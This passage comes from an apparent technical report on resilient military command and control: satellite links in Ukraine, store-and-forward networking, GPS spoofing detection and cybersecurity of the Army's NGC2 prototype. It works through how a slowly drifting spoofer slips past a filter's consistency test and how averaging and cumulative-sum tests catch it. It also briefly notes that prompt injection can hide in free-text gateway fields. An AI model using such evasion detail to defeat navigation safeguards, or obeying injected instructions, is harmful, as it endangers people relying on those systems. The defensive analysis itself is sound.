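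After Ukraine detected a Russian drone using Starlink in late January 2026, one countermeasure was a speed limit on terminals, provisionally about 75 km/h, according to The Record, citing the Ukrainian military outlet ArmyInform. Most Russian strike drones fly faster than that. Ukraine's own forces were exempt through special accounts on Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments and militaries. On the night of October 14, Ukrainian drones with these accounts began losing their connections at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). At least three units reported losing contact at 75 km/h. This pattern is consistent with a lapse in the exemption, which would have made Ukrainian drones subject to the speed limit.

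Who caused the limits on Ukraine's Starshield service remains disputed. In The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), two US officials and a Western official said the order came from inside the White House, while a senior US official denied that the president had made any such request. Ukraine complained of a 161 km/h cap again in November, but SpaceX told Altman that nothing had changed (*Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*, 2026). Vivdych's *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (2026) reports that by December 2, Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, was saying he had restricted only Starlink, while Kyiv was saying SpaceX had cited a technical issue.

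The reported effects are more consistent than the explanations for them. President Zelensky said interceptor drones could no longer catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones. Rob Lee, a military analyst who had spoken to a frontline unit, told Altman that some strike drones had to fly slower than necessary and that Russia was shooting down more of them. Lee said the effect on the wider battle was still hard to judge.

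A PACE plan that ranks Starlink first and Starshield second has something closer to one path than two, because Starshield uses the Starlink satellites as its backbone. A separate service is hard to get. Ukraine is developing its own satellite system, but its officials concede that it won't come close to replacing SpaceX's. Tucker and Lawrence (2026) report in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* that NATO members also want their own systems. Flynn (2026) reports in *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, Russia already uses a new national network, Rassvet, for military communications over Ukraine.

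National ownership removes the risk that a supplier changes the terms, but it doesn't protect the ground equipment that a headquarters needs to use a satellite. In the 2026 war with Iran, an attack on the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain destroyed large satellite terminals that had carried high-capacity military traffic, as images in The Space Review show. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), counted at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at US sites in the region, including communications equipment.

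### One message through a broken network

When every path is down, the network can still store a message and deliver it later. Most internet traffic needs a working path between sender and receiver for the whole exchange, and the connection eventually times out without one. *Bundle Protocol Version 7*, by Burleigh, Fall and Birrane, specifies a method for networks in which the two may never be connected at the same moment. Each computer along the way, called a node, stores the message, carries it if the node moves, and forwards it when a link appears. The message travels in a bundle with whatever the recipient needs to use it, because the recipient may be unable to request missing information.

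Suppose a scout team receives the drone's report of three armored vehicles at 14:00 and addresses it to the battalion command post. The scouts' node stamps the bundle with its source, its creation time and a lifetime of twenty minutes, since the vehicles may leave. At 14:01 a jammer cuts the link to the relay vehicle, and the node stores the bundle. At 14:06 a supply truck passes, takes a copy by short-range radio and drives on toward the command post. At 14:09 the relay vehicle reaches higher ground and the link opens for ten seconds. The node sends a second copy, which arrives almost at once. When the truck reaches the command post at 14:12, the node there drops the truck's copy because its source and creation time match a bundle it already has.

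In ten seconds, a 10 kbit/s link can carry 12,500 bytes, enough for 125 hundred-byte reports or 0.4 percent of a photograph of about 3 MB. If the photograph is first in the queue, no report gets through in that time. The unit therefore needs to rank its messages, perhaps with orders and target reports first, then requests for fuel and ammunition, then pictures. The protocol also allows a node to split the photograph into fragments and send them in any time left over.

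When a network sends urgent messages first, a steady stream of them can hold up a request for fuel until the tanks run out, so designers often reserve a small share of the link for lower-priority messages. Users who notice that urgent messages arrive first also start marking everything urgent, and the ranking loses its value. Designers need to set message lifetimes carefully too, so that a target report expires but an order to cease fire does not.

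Burleigh and colleagues state that the protocol itself does not ensure delivery and leaves that to extensions or to the applications. An application can request a receipt, but the receipt has to return through the same damaged network. A command post that orders a battery to fire ten rounds and hears nothing cannot tell whether the order or the receipt was lost. The safe course is to resend the order under its original number, so that the battery's software recognizes the repeat and the crew doesn't fire another ten rounds.

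### When two copies disagree

Units keep working when they are cut off, and their records diverge. Suppose the scouts and the brigade both have an entry for the three vehicles. While the link is down, the scouts get closer, see that the vehicles are inflatable and mark the entry "decoy". The brigade, relying on a second drone's report, moves the same entry two kilometers north. When the link returns, the two databases hold different versions of the entry.

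The simplest rule keeps whichever change has the later time stamp. It is easy to program, but here it would erase the scouts' discovery if the brigade's edit came a minute later. It also requires accurate clocks and software that compares when someone saw the vehicles, rather than when the report arrived.

A better method counts the edits made at each place. Before the break, both copies carry the same counts (scouts 1, brigade 0). Each side then makes one edit during the break, so the scouts' copy has (2, 0) and the brigade's has (1, 1). If both counts in one copy were at least as high as those in the other, that copy would include everything in the other and could safely replace it. But each copy is ahead in one count, which proves that the two sides made changes without seeing each other's. The software can then keep both versions and alert an analyst, who may realize that the second drone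 saw different vehicles.

Comparing records after a link returns cannot resolve every conflict. For example, two cut-off commanders may each assign the last missile to a different target. The system can refuse such assignments until the link returns, but this leaves the missile unused in the meantime. Alternatively, the brigade can divide the ammunition beforehand so that each commander spends only a fixed share. This works however long the break lasts, although one commander may run out while the other has ammunition to spare.

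### What has to sit with the unit

Storing and forwarding does little for a commander whose map, fusion software and AI models run in a distant data center. After the 2025 Starlink outage, Oleksandr Dmitriev, the founder of a Ukrainian system that gathers video from thousands of drone crews, said relying on cloud services to command units was a "huge risk", according to Arab News.

Data centers are also targets. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon divides its cloud regions into availability zones, groups of data centers far enough apart that a fire or power cut should affect only one zone. An enemy, however, can choose to hit several on the same day. The strikes took two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes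 hit three AWS data centers*. The US military runs the unclassified version of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, on Amazon's cloud, and it did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The case is good evidence that an enemy can disable cloud regions in wartime, but it doesn't show whether the strikes harmed military operations.

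What a unit needs locally depends partly on what it could still download in an emergency. A language model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, is 4 gigabytes and would take 37 days to download over a 10 kbit/s link. Models, maps and fusion software therefore have to be on the unit's own computers before the fighting starts, along with cryptographic keys that will stay valid beyond the longest expected isolation. Training new models and searching years of imagery can stay in the cloud, since a battalion can do without them for a week.

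Local copies go stale at different rates. A terrain map stays accurate for months, and so does a recognition model, unless the enemy changes its camouflage or brings in a new vehicle. Positions can be out of date within minutes. A vehicle that drives off at 30 km/h could be anywhere within 10 km after twenty minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometers. The positions of parked vehicles stay accurate longer. If the vehicles stay for two hours on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment, the chance that they are still there after t hours is e^(−t/2). That gives 85 percent after twenty minutes, 37 percent after two hours and 5 percent after six. A map that shows reports of all three ages with the same icon misleads the commander, even if every report was true when the drone sent it.

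Authority to act without contact must also be granted beforehand, because an order cannot cross a dead link. A usable grant specifies the permitted action, where it applies, what evidence is required and when it ends. For example, a battery commander who loses contact may fire on vehicles north of the river if two sensors have reported them within the last twenty minutes, until contact returns or 6 a.m. The grant constrains the brigade too, because it cannot warn the battery if it sends a patrol north of the river during the break. The brigade must also accept that the enemy can choose when the grant takes effect by jamming the link.

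Lines of authority are less settled for AI. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026), a report for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, first recommends clarifying who holds authority over AI systems throughout their life. Daniels argues that the technology is advancing faster than the authorities, testing and training that troops need before they can trust it at the front.

### C2 Fix and the battles at Fort Irwin

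The US Army has fielded Command and Control Fix, or C2 Fix, as a stopgap for some of these problems before NGC2. It gave the package of mostly commercial equipment to three divisions and one brigade of a fourth. According to GAO, C2 Fix comprised 19 hardware technologies as of April 2025, including antennas tethered to drones and kits that connect different types of radio.

Raising an antenna on a tether extends its range. Over flat ground, the maximum distance between two linked antennas is about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometers, where h₁ and h₂ are their heights in meters. Two antennas at 2 m reach about 12 km. Raising one to 100 m extends this to 47 km, which may remove the need for two or three relays. The added height also lets an enemy detect and jam the antenna from farther away, so a crew has good reason to fly it no higher than the link requires.

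After field trials in 2024 and 2025, the Army concluded that it should strengthen and waterproof the commercial kits for mud, mountains and dense forest. It also added communications hardware after tests showed that units needed more. An Army official told GAO that C2 Fix had been successful because commanders could set up and take down command posts quickly and still communicate. That mobility is useful against artillery, but the assessment is one official's judgment, not a measurement of how the links held up under jamming.

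The National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California, provides better evidence on jamming. Its resident opposing force, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, fights visiting brigades with simulated bullets and real jammers. The regiment's officers told Breaking Defense that they cannot shut down a brigade's communications completely. A new satellite upgrade for battalion headquarters and above is particularly hard to jam, and lower units can usually switch to another channel. The PACE plan (primary, alternate, contingency, emergency) therefore works in the narrow sense that jamming does not cut off all of a brigade's communications.

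The brigades still suffer when they switch to backup channels. They replace a live digital map with static-filled voice calls or text chat, and messages between higher and lower headquarters take longer. Commanders can't keep up with the battle, and their subunits move without coordination, so the opposing force can destroy them one at a time. Voice backups are also vulnerable to deception, and the regiment has also tested AI-generated imitations of visiting commanders giving false orders.

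These accounts come from the officers who did the jamming, and they give no figures for how much slower decisions became. The regiment also has more jammers and drones than a typical brigade. Still, it has the same digital maps and command systems as the rest of the Army, and its commander, Col. Kevin Black, says that losing them does not slow it down. The regiment sends information over its primary and backup channels all the time, so its soldiers already know how to use the emergency radio when they need it. The captain or lieutenant at the front decides when to switch and acts without waiting for approval. That habit takes practice, and Capt. Jake Thomas, who heads the regiment's information warfare section, has had seven years of it there at eight to ten battles a year, far more than the Army could give every brigade.

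## Detecting false position and time signals

Satellite navigation supplies both position and time to most of a decision system. A brigade with four kinds of radio can still lose several at once if they all set their clocks by the same satellite signal. Jamming leaves the receiver with no fix, while successful spoofing gives it a fix that looks normal but has the wrong position or time.

### How a receiver computes position and time

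Each satellite of the US Global Positioning System (GPS) broadcasts a known code, its orbit and the exact time of transmission. The receiver notes when the code arrives and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get the distance. A satellite directly overhead is about 20,200 km away, so its signal takes 67 milliseconds. The satellites carry atomic clocks, but most receivers have a cheap quartz clock, and an error of one microsecond in it shifts every measured distance by 300 m. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as one more unknown:

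measured distance = true distance + speed of light × clock error

A satellite navigation receiver solves for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs signals from four satellites. Solving for the clock error also gives it accurate time. With a fifth satellite, the receiver can check for faults, because an error in one signal makes the equations inconsistent. But a spoofer that imitates all the satellites can pass this check by transmitting signals that are consistent with each other.

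Satellite navigation signals are very weak because each satellite spreads a few tens of watts over nearly half the Earth. The main civil signal reaches the ground at about 1.4 × 10^−16 watts, about 50 times weaker than the thermal noise in the receiver. The receiver can recover it only because it is 2 MHz wide and carries just 50 bits per second, which gives a processing gain of 46 dB. With the 10 dB requirement and 2 dB of losses used earlier for radio links, the jamming margin is 34 dB. A 10 W jammer on an aircraft 50 km away exceeds the satellite signal by 38 dB, which is more than this margin, so it breaks reception. A spoofer needs far less power because it only has to imitate the satellite signal. From a kilometer away with a clear line of sight, it can match the real signal's strength with less than a millionth of a watt.

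### Equipment that shares the same clock

Two frequency-hopping radios have to be on the same channel at the same moment. At 3,300 hops a second, each hop lasts about 300 microseconds, so a clock that is wrong by that much puts a radio on the wrong channel every time. Some radios can search for the right timing, but the search takes longer the further off the clock is.

When radios change keys on a schedule, encryption also depends on accurate time. A radio whose clock is a day ahead will try tomorrow's key and fail to read today's messages. Setting the clock back is more dangerous, because if a receiver relies on time stamps to reject recorded orders, a spoofer who sets its clock back a day can make it accept one of yesterday's orders as new.

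In data fusion, clock errors cause position errors. If two radars' clocks differ by one second, they report an aircraft flying at 250 meters per second in two places 250 meters apart, and the software may display two aircraft. Clock errors also affect the store-and-forward network described earlier. A node whose clock is twenty minutes fast deletes a fresh target report with a twenty-minute lifetime as soon as it arrives.

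### Encrypted and authenticated signals

Anyone can generate the civil GPS codes, because they are public. The military signal, M-code, uses a sequence that depends on a secret key, so a spoofer without the key cannot produce it. M-code also puts most of its power in parts of the band away from the main civil signal, which lets US forces jam civil reception in an area with less harm to their own. A receiver can lock onto M-code without finding the civil signal first. Strong enough interference can still jam M-code. Future satellites will be able to concentrate a stronger M-code signal on one region, according to *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise*, from the Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E).

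Civil users cannot be given the secret key, because anyone who had it could forge signals. Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, instead releases each key after using it. Its authentication service, OSNMA, entered operation in July 2025. A satellite broadcasts its navigation data, then an authentication tag made with a key that it has not yet disclosed. About half a minute later it broadcasts the key, and the receiver can check the tag. A spoofer can read the key by then too, but a tag forged with it arrives too late to be accepted.

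The receiver still has to confirm that the key came from Galileo. The operators generate a long chain of keys, computing each key from the previous one with a one-way function, which is easy to calculate forward and impractical to reverse. They disclose the keys in the opposite order, so nobody can work out the next key from those already disclosed, and they digitally sign the first key they disclose. A receiver can check a new key by applying the function to it and comparing the result with an older key it already trusts. The receiver also needs the time from another source, accurate to within about half a minute. Otherwise a spoofer could set the receiver's clock back and use keys that Galileo has already disclosed.

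OSNMA authenticates the data on Galileo's open signal, but a receiver computes distance from when the ranging code arrives, and that code is still public. An enemy can copy genuine data as it arrives and retransmit it with altered timing. Even M-code is vulnerable to a simpler replay, in which the enemy picks up all the satellite signals with one antenna and rebroadcasts them. A receiver that locks onto the copy computes the position of the enemy's antenna, and its clock runs late by however long the copy took to reach it from that antenna.

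### Directions, motion and local clocks

Genuine satellite signals arrive from many directions, while a simple spoofer sends all its signals from one antenna. A receiver with two antennas can detect this by comparing each signal's phase at the two antennas, which differs when the signal reaches one slightly before the other. If the antennas are half a wavelength apart, about 9.5 cm for the main civil signal, the phase shift is 180 degrees times the cosine of the angle between the signal and the line joining them. Satellites at 30, 60 and 100 degrees give shifts of 156, 90 and −31 degrees, while a spoofer at 80 degrees gives a shift of 31 degrees for every satellite it imitates. The same hardware can also suppress the false signals by null steering. An enemy can counter this detection method with several transmitters in different places, and reflections from a vehicle's own hull make the measurement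 less accurate.

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and a computer uses these measurements to work out how far the vehicle has moved. The sensors receive no signal, so an enemy has nothing to jam, but their errors grow quickly. A constant error in measured acceleration, a, produces a position error of ½at² after time t. An acceleration error of a thousandth of the Earth's gravity puts the position off by 18 m after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. Better sensors drift less but cost and weigh more. On a truck, wheel odometers slow the growth of the error. An early version of the Army's handheld system attached an inertial module to the soldier's boot and used footsteps to do the same.

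A good local clock keeps radios synchronized through jamming and helps them detect replayed signals. A quartz clock that is off by one part in a million drifts by 300 microseconds, a full hop in the example above, in five minutes. An atomic clock accurate to one part in 10 billion takes about 35 days to drift that far. If an enemy rebroadcasts satellite signals from 3 km away, the copies make the received time at least 10 microseconds late. An hour after its last good fix, the atomic clock is off by only 0.36 microseconds, so it can reveal the delay. The quartz clock may be off by 3.6 milliseconds by then, which is too much to detect it.

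A receiver can also get its position from other sources. A drone can match its camera image with a stored map, although this works poorly over water, fresh snow or fog. Navigation signals from satellites at 550 km would arrive about 31 dB stronger than GPS for the same transmitter and antennas. Signals from powerful ground stations can be stronger still, but an enemy can attack the stations. The U.S. Army's approach is to combine several sources. In Inside GNSS's *U.S. Army Taking a Layered Approach to PNT*, the Army's manager for positioning and timing says that inertial units, wheel odometers and small atomic clocks both check satellite signals and take over when those signals fail.

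### The consistency test

Most navigation computers combine these sources in a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next position from the last one and the measured motion, compares the prediction with the new satellite fix, and moves its estimate part of the way toward the fix. It also keeps track of how large the errors in both should be, which allows a test for false fixes. For a horizontal position, with equal and independent errors to the east and north, the test computes

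score = (east gap² + north gap²) / (prediction variance + fix variance)

Each variance is the square of the expected error in one direction. When all the signals are genuine and the errors follow a bell curve, the score follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, one per direction. The chance that it exceeds a value T is e^(−T/2). A designer who accepts one false alarm per thousand tests sets T at 13.8.

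Suppose a truck's filter is set for a standard deviation of 6 m in its predicted position and 8 m in the satellite fix. The variances add up to 36 + 64 = 100. A new fix lands 30 m east and 40 m north of the prediction, so its score is (900 + 1,600) / 100 = 25. This is above the threshold of 13.8, so the filter rejects the fix. Ordinary errors would produce a score this high about once in 270,000 tests. A fix 15 m east and 20 m north of the prediction scores 6.25 and passes.

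The threshold is a compromise between limiting false alarms and catching false fixes. If the test runs once a second, a false-alarm rate of one per thousand means a false alarm about every 17 minutes, and a crew that sees that many will soon ignore them. Raising the threshold to 25 cuts false alarms to one every three days, but lets through fixes up to 50 m from the prediction instead of 37 m.

### Drifting slowly past the test

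A spoofer can avoid large gaps by starting at the truck's true position and moving the false fix away gradually. Each false fix that the filter accepts shifts its estimate toward the false position, so the next prediction starts from the wrong place.

In the example, the filter moves 36 percent of the way toward each accepted fix, because the prediction accounts for 36 of the 100 units of variance. If the spoofer moves the false fix away from the truck at 2 meters per second, the gap between the predicted position and the false fix settles at 5.6 m, where the 36 percent correction equals the 2 m added each second. This gap contributes only 0.31 to the score, far below the threshold, and after ten minutes the false fix is 1.2 km from the truck.

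The spoofing is still detectable because the gaps are all in the same direction. Without spoofing, gaps scatter around zero, and the average of 60 of them has an expected error of only 10/√60, or 1.3 m, along each axis. Measured against that error, an average gap of 5.6 m scores 18.5, which exceeds the threshold. A test on one-minute averages would usually catch this spoofer when the fix is about 120 m off.

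A cumulative-sum test does not need a fixed window. It divides each gap in a given direction by its expected error, subtracts an allowance, and adds the result to a running total that never falls below zero. The total stays low when the gaps come from ordinary error and climbs when they persist in that direction. With an allowance of 0.28 and an alarm threshold of 12, the test would catch the same drift in about 40 seconds and give a false alarm roughly every three hours.

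Slower drift is harder to catch. At 0.2 meters per second the average gap is a tenth as large, so the averaging test needs a hundred times as many fixes. Collecting them takes about 75 minutes, and by then the false position is about 900 meters off. An ordinary fault can produce the same drift, such as a wheel odometer that reads 2 percent high on a truck moving at 10 meters per second. If the filter uses satellite fixes to estimate and correct such faults, it may attribute the spoofed drift to the odometer and wrongly adjust the odometer's readings. Better inertial sensors and odometers help because they drift less on their own, which makes spoofed drift easier to detect.

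In 2013 Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas at Austin used gradual spoofing to lead a 65-meter yacht off course in the Mediterranean. The crew steered to correct what looked like ordinary drift, and no alarm sounded. When a ship goes off course outside an experiment, the cause is usually harder to establish. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah in May 2025, and the maritime data company Windward attributed the accident to GPS interference. Analysts could study the positions the ship broadcast, but those do not show what the crew saw on radar or why they did not rely on it.

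By the time an alarm sounds, the false signal has already shifted the filter's position estimate, so rejecting the signal is not enough. The computer has to return to a position saved before the drift began and rebuild the route from inertial and odometer records. It also has to mark as suspect any target reports it sent after the drift began.

### What the Army's tests found

The US Army has put several of these defenses into two products. The Mounted Assured Positioning, Navigation, and Timing System (MAPS) is installed on vehicles and combines an M-code receiver, an anti-jam antenna and other sources of position and time. DAPS, the dismounted version, is a handheld device for soldiers on foot.

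Soldiers tested the second generation of MAPS at Yakima, Washington, in February 2024. It kept providing reliable position and time where the Army's older receiver could not, according to DOT&E's *Mounted Assured Positioning, Navigation, and Timing System (MAPS)*. MAPS had one failure of an essential function. It has no screen, and the separate system that displays its output failed three times. DOT&E suggested adding a screen so that crews can still see their position if that system fails.

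DAPS had no essential failures and outperformed the older receiver in its November 2023 test at Fort Huachuca, Arizona. But DOT&E's *Dismounted Assured Positioning, Navigation, and Timing System (DAPS)* reports that the device's positions and threat warnings became less accurate under "very challenging" threats. The soldiers asked for training in adjusting how often and how readily the device warned them. Adjusting the warnings probably involves the same tradeoff between false alarms and missed attacks as setting the chi-square threshold.

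These results are good evidence that the new devices beat the old one, but they give little indication of the margin, because DOT&E classified the details, including how strong the jamming was and whether any spoofed signal drifted slowly. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no new performance results for either device, but it records that the Army finished equipping its Stryker brigades with MAPS in July 2025 and planned a further test on armored brigades' vehicles for early 2026. DOT&E had advised the Army to keep testing MAPS against evolving threats, but ended its own oversight of both programs in July 2025.

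In the same annual report, DOT&E also urged the Army to fire its new Precision Strike Missile under realistic countermeasures to measure the effect of GPS jamming. It asked for test shots of an extended-range guided rocket in places where terrain does not shield it from electronic attack.

### How far M-code has spread

The first satellite able to broadcast M-code was launched in 2005, and the Pentagon had hoped to begin using the signal across the services in 2009. By July 2026 the Army had fielded nearly 4,000 M-code receivers and was ready to field 2,000 more by the end of September, according to Breaking Defense's *Light at the end of M-code's tunnel?* (2026). GAO estimates that all the services could need up to a million receivers for some 700 weapon systems. The Army's count leaves out receivers fielded by the other services, but it is still a very small fraction of that estimate.

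Testing of the receiver card for ground vehicles is complete, but the card for ships and aircraft is further behind. Its first aircraft, the Army's Gray Eagle drone, did not meet the accuracy requirement, and the Pentagon relaxed the requirement after the Army concluded that it did not need the extra accuracy. DOT&E notes in its GPS report that Gray Eagle does not pass position data to GPS-guided weapons, so the card still needs a test on an aircraft that does, such as the B-2 bomber. The destroyer test has slipped from 2025 to fiscal year 2027, partly because the Navy has had trouble sparing a ship. Officials expect the receivers for the F-16 and F-22 fighters to be ready for installation in fiscal year 2028.

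OCX, the planned replacement for the ground system that controls the satellites, has been a larger failure. DOT&E had warned that its delays put US and allied troops at risk because full M-code was not yet available for operations. The Pentagon canceled OCX on April 17, 2026, after spending about $6.27 billion. Tests had found problems that could have endangered existing GPS services, according to U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026). The Space Force will upgrade the old control system, which already supports a core version of M-code. It also needs a new way to control the satellites that carry the stronger regional signal, because their planned control software was to build on OCX. Receivers that can use that signal are still in development.

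Small drones are not due to get M-code. The only uncrewed Army aircraft that will get it is Gray Eagle, which is the size of a light aircraft. An Army spokesperson told Breaking Defense that small drones' limits on size, weight and power will "require other solutions". A small reconnaissance drone that reports three vehicles at the edge of a wood will therefore have to check its coordinates by other means, such as its camera, inertial sensors and clock.

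## Protecting software, keys and data from intruders

An intruder inside a command post's computers can change the grid reference in a genuine target report, and the artillery battery will then receive a correctly encrypted order to fire at the wrong place. Defenders try to keep intruders out, limit how much of the system they can reach if they get in, and shorten the time they go undetected.

### From a stolen password to the target list

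Suppose an enemy steals the password of a clerk who orders fuel for a battalion. Many older networks check users when they enter and largely trust them afterwards. On such a network, the intruder can use the clerk's account to find the server that holds the target list and exploit a flaw in the server. The intruder can then edit a few reports, delete the records of those edits and install a program that keeps access open after the clerk changes the password.

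Zero trust replaces the single check at the network's edge with a check on every request. When a clerk's account requests a file, a policy server checks who is asking, from which device, and whether the clerk's job requires that file. If logging in also requires a physical card, a stolen password is not enough to get in. An intruder who takes over the laptop after the clerk has logged in will pass the identity check, and then the limits on what each user can open matter most. If the clerk can open only the 200 files about fuel on a network of 10,000, the intruder can read 2 percent of the files instead of all of them, and cannot open the target list.

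These checks depend on the network they protect. A company cut off by jamming cannot reach the brigade's policy server, so its own computer has to store permissions and decide whom to let in. If that computer accepts stored permissions for 12 hours, an account that the brigade cancels at noon may work until midnight. A shorter limit would lock out the company's own soldiers during a long outage.

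Tamper-evident logs make it harder to hide an intruder's edits. Each entry contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entire previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks every link after it. An intruder who controls the server could recompute the entire chain, so the server regularly sends its latest hash to a separate machine for later comparison. A hash is typically 32 bytes and takes 0.03 seconds to send even on a 10 kbit/s link. A mismatch shows that somebody altered the history, but staff can restore the original entries only if they also kept copies elsewhere. They need those entries to find every report the intruder touched.

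Signature checks stop a computer from running programs that an intruder tries to leave behind. The developer computes a hash of the program and signs it with a private key, and the computer checks the signature with the matching public key before running the program. The signature shows who released the program and that nobody has changed it since. It gives no protection if the intruder got into the developer's build system before the program was signed. In 2020, Russian intelligence did this to the US company SolarWinds, which then signed the altered update and sent it to thousands of customers. Old versions also carry valid signatures but may contain flaws that the developer has since fixed, so computers need a counter that prevents a return to earlier versions.

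A one-way gateway has a light source on one side of an optical fiber and only a detector on the other, so data can enter a secret network but cannot leave by the same route. Because the sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, it has to repeat the message or add error-correcting bits. Harmful data can still enter, but a strict filter reduces that risk by accepting only a fixed format, such as a vehicle count, a ten-digit grid reference and a time. A free-text field is harder to filter because it can contain hidden instructions for a language model to follow, an attack called prompt injection.

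Commands also need gateways that pass data in both directions between classification levels, and these are harder to secure. DOT&E placed these gateways under its oversight after a review found that they needed more testing, according to its fiscal year 2023 report, *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*. The report also describes tests by red teams, friendly hackers who play the enemy. Perimeter defenses were effective at most of the commands tested, but red teams that got inside generally succeeded.

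DOT&E had not yet seen a complete zero-trust system in 2022 or 2023, but partial versions helped. In its fiscal year 2022 assessments, at least two commands had hardened their headquarters networks so well that red teams could not move around in them even after being given access. The assessments also found units that relied on defenses run by higher headquarters and did not know those defenses had failed. This is a common-cause failure like those in radio networks, but it is harder to notice because communications don't stop.

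### Memory-safe code and mathematical proof

The intruder in the example needed a flaw in the target server, and many such flaws are memory errors. A program written in C might reserve 100 bytes for an incoming message and then copy the message in without checking its length. A 140-byte message overwrites the 40 bytes after the reserved space, which may include the address of the instruction the processor will run next. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully can take control of the program. Microsoft said in 2019 that about 70 percent of the security flaws it fixed each year were memory errors.

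Memory-safe languages such as Rust check the length of data being copied and stop the copy if the data won't fit in the memory set aside for it. An attacker may still crash the program and make it unavailable, but doesn't gain control of it. Armies have a lot of old C code, and rewriting it by hand is slow. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a program called TRACTOR that aims to translate C into Rust automatically. Memory safety doesn't prevent logic errors, such as a server failing to check whether a clerk is allowed to see the target list.

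Formal verification can also rule out some logical errors, by proving from a program's code that it meets a written specification for every possible input. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of inputs, since even a hundred-byte message has 2^800 possible values. The best-known example of a verified program is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that divides a computer into compartments. One proof shows that its code follows its specification, and further proofs show that software in one compartment cannot read or change another's memory except through channels the designer allowed. The original work took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of C.

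DARPA tried this on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, which ran from 2012 to 2017. One of them was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Engineers put seL4 on its mission computer and ran the camera software in its own compartment. In 2015 a red team began with control of the camera compartment and had six weeks to get further. It could crash the camera software but could not reach the rest of the computer. In a later test the attack took place in flight, and the helicopter kept flying normally.

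The camera software in that trial had not been proven correct and remained vulnerable, so an attacker who controlled the camera could still have sent false pictures to the crew. The kernel's proof also assumes that the processor behaves as its manual describes, and it does not cover timing leaks, in which one program infers another's secrets from small delays. Engineers can also configure a proven kernel badly by opening a channel between compartments that should be separate. The specification itself can also be wrong. If it allows every user to read every file, software proven to meet it will allow that too.

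Proofs were also hard to maintain, because a change in the code can break them. DARPA's successor program PROVERS is developing tools that let software engineers who are not proof specialists keep proofs valid as the code changes. Such tools matter for systems like NGC2, whose suppliers change their software every few weeks. Realistically, an army would verify the small parts that everything else depends on, such as the kernel, the gateway filter and the code that checks signatures, and use other defenses for the rest.

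### The September 2025 memo on NGC2

The Army's NGC2 prototype lacked basic controls when Army security official Gabriele Chiulli assessed it in an internal memo on September 5, 2025. Anduril had won a $100 million contract about two months earlier to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, which carries Reuters' reporting, quotes the memo's central complaint: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Chiulli added that the Army could not verify that the software was secure.

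Any authorized user of the platform could open all applications and data, regardless of clearance or need, so the fuel clerk's stolen account would have given an intruder direct access to the target list. The platform kept no log of what users did, so nobody could have reconstructed the theft. It also hosted third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 flaws awaiting review. These counts overstate the danger somewhat, because scanning tools flag many flaws that an attacker cannot use, but without a review the Army could not tell which ones mattered. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the platform as "very high risk", given how likely an enemy was to gain lasting, undetectable access.

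Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said no vulnerabilities had been found in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army rank and reduce the flaws. In Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*, Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said the company had switched on features that its Lattice software already had but that the initial prototype had not included.

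Luckey's explanation is plausible, and it agrees with the memo's main point that the prototype ran without those features. Palantir's reply covers only its own product, but missing access rules and unvetted applications from other companies can make a combined system unsafe even if one supplier's product has no flaw. Eleven days after the memo, on September 16, soldiers at Fort Carson were already firing live howitzer missions in the prototype's first exercise.

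The Army's under secretary, Mike Obadal, objected to the memo's form, saying that writing a memo "is not how we're going to do business" and that a conversation with the right people would have been easy. But a written assessment, like a network's logs, lets the next tester see what was wrong and check whether somebody fixed it, though a conversation may well get a setting fixed faster.

Lattice has since become more important. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer for NGC2, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026). By the 2026 exercise at Fort Irwin, the platform combined more than 40 applications. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system, and that security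 teams keep scanning it afterwards. The Army turned away vendors that could not meet the requirements. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether it was compromised.

This directly answers the memo's complaint about unvetted software, and the tools isolated the application during a test, which is better evidence than a promise. But the whole account comes from Army officials, and none of them told Axios how the system now limits what each user can see. Automatic isolation may also cut off an application when commanders most need it, if the tools misclassify heavy use in a battle as an attack.

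Soldiers' habits also limit security. An earlier version of the tablet software made troops type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves, inside moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors change it so that soldiers log in once and further checks run in the background. This is sensible because people will find a way around a secure login they can't use. But a single login also makes an unlocked tablet more useful to whoever picks it up, so the background checks have to detect a change of user.

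### Cyberattacks that arrive by radio
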